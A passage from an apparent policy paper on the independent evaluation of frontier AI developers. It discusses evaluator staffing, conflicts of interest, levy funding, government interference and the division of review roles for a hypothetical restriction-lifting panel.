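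The paper suggests drawing on academic researchers, and letting recent company employees do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead. Money can pay to train more people, but not within a month. The methods also need work. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If the evaluators can't run a convincing test, the panel should say plainly that nobody knows whether the condition has been met. The minister can then pay for better tests, and won't mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of danger.

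Strict rules could also leave only industry experts if they excluded people for their opinions, since those who warn about AI have usually published more opinions than a company's engineers. The invented panel instead excludes people for shares, current jobs and job offers, and it balances opinions among its members. These rules apply equally to both sides, but they are harder on people from industry, who are more likely to own AI shares. Former employees can sell their shares before joining, which was difficult when most leading developers were private companies. It is easier for former Anthropic staff now that the company's shares trade publicly.

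Evaluators funded by a levy would still depend on money from the industry they examine. Other professions often consider an auditor's independence at risk when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. If five developers of equal size paid the levy, each would provide 20 percent of it. But no developer could reward or punish an evaluator by changing its own payment, and preventing that is the levy's main purpose. Developers could still lobby together for a smaller levy, or the money could run out if several of them failed. A reserve that covers two or three years of work would help with both problems. Funding from ordinary taxes would depend less on the industry, though legislators could cut that too.

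Governments also have a stake in the outcome. They may want powerful AI for their armed forces, tax revenue from AI companies, or good news before an election. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a law put government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary decide, a president who wanted a particular answer would have several ways to get it.

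Private verifiers would not necessarily be better than government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government evaluations could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. It also identifies a weakness in a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline: a government that wanted to help developers could simply understaff its evaluators. In the invented review, a missed deadline leaves the restriction in force, so a government that wants to keep the restriction may be tempted to delay the review. The law should therefore let the company ask a court to order that the review be completed.

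Dividing the jobs limits what any one interested party can do. A government that wanted to lift the restriction too early would have to influence a lottery, two evaluators and a panel whose dissents are public. Safety organizations are useful even if they are biased, as accelerationists claim, because they have every reason to notice and object. If a government wanted to keep the restriction too long, developers and accelerationists would have as much reason to object, so they need the same right to see the evidence and publish criticism.
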